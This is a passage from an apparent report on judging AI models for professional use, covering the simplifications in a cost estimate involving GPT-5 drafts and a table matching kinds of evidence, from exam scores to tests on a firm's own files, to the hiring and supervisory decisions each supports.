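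Other simplifications make the model look less useful than it is. The estimate leaves out the cost of reviewing the professionals' own work, which a supervisor often does anyway, and assumes that this work is always usable. It also assumes that an expert who rejects a draft starts again from scratch, though many flawed drafts are quicker to repair. Experts rated much of the GPT-5 work that lost to the professional's as acceptable but weaker, and a busy firm might use some of it unchanged.

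### Which decisions each kind of evidence supports

A supervisor can treat a high benchmark score from a bank or insurer as background. It is more useful to ask which files the firm tested, who graded them, what limit on errors it set beforehand, and how many errors its reviewers missed. Even a 95% on the bar exam can't replace those answers, and a firm that has them doesn't need an exam score. Low scores deserve more attention than high ones. If a model failed a test on local insurance rules even with its usual documents, the supervisor can fairly ask why the firm lets it advise customers on those rules.

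For an employer, the kinds of evidence support different steps towards using a model.

| Evidence | Decisions it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score | Rejecting a model that lacks knowledge the job requires, if it had the same tools in the exam as it would have at work. Separating very strong models from very weak ones. | Which of the leading models to choose, and whether any of them can do the job |
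| Work-task benchmark | Choosing two or three models to try, and the tasks to try them on | How the model compares with the firm's own staff, and how many errors survive review |
| Randomised trial | Forecasting time saved and changes in quality for similar staff on similar tasks | Effects over months or years, and results with newer models |
| Records from other firms | Planning training, access to systems and checks against known failures | How much of a reported gain came from the model, if firms or workers chose whether to use it |
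| Test on the firm's own files | Approving one version of a model for one job, with a fixed amount of review | Kinds of file that were not in the sample, and the next version of the model |
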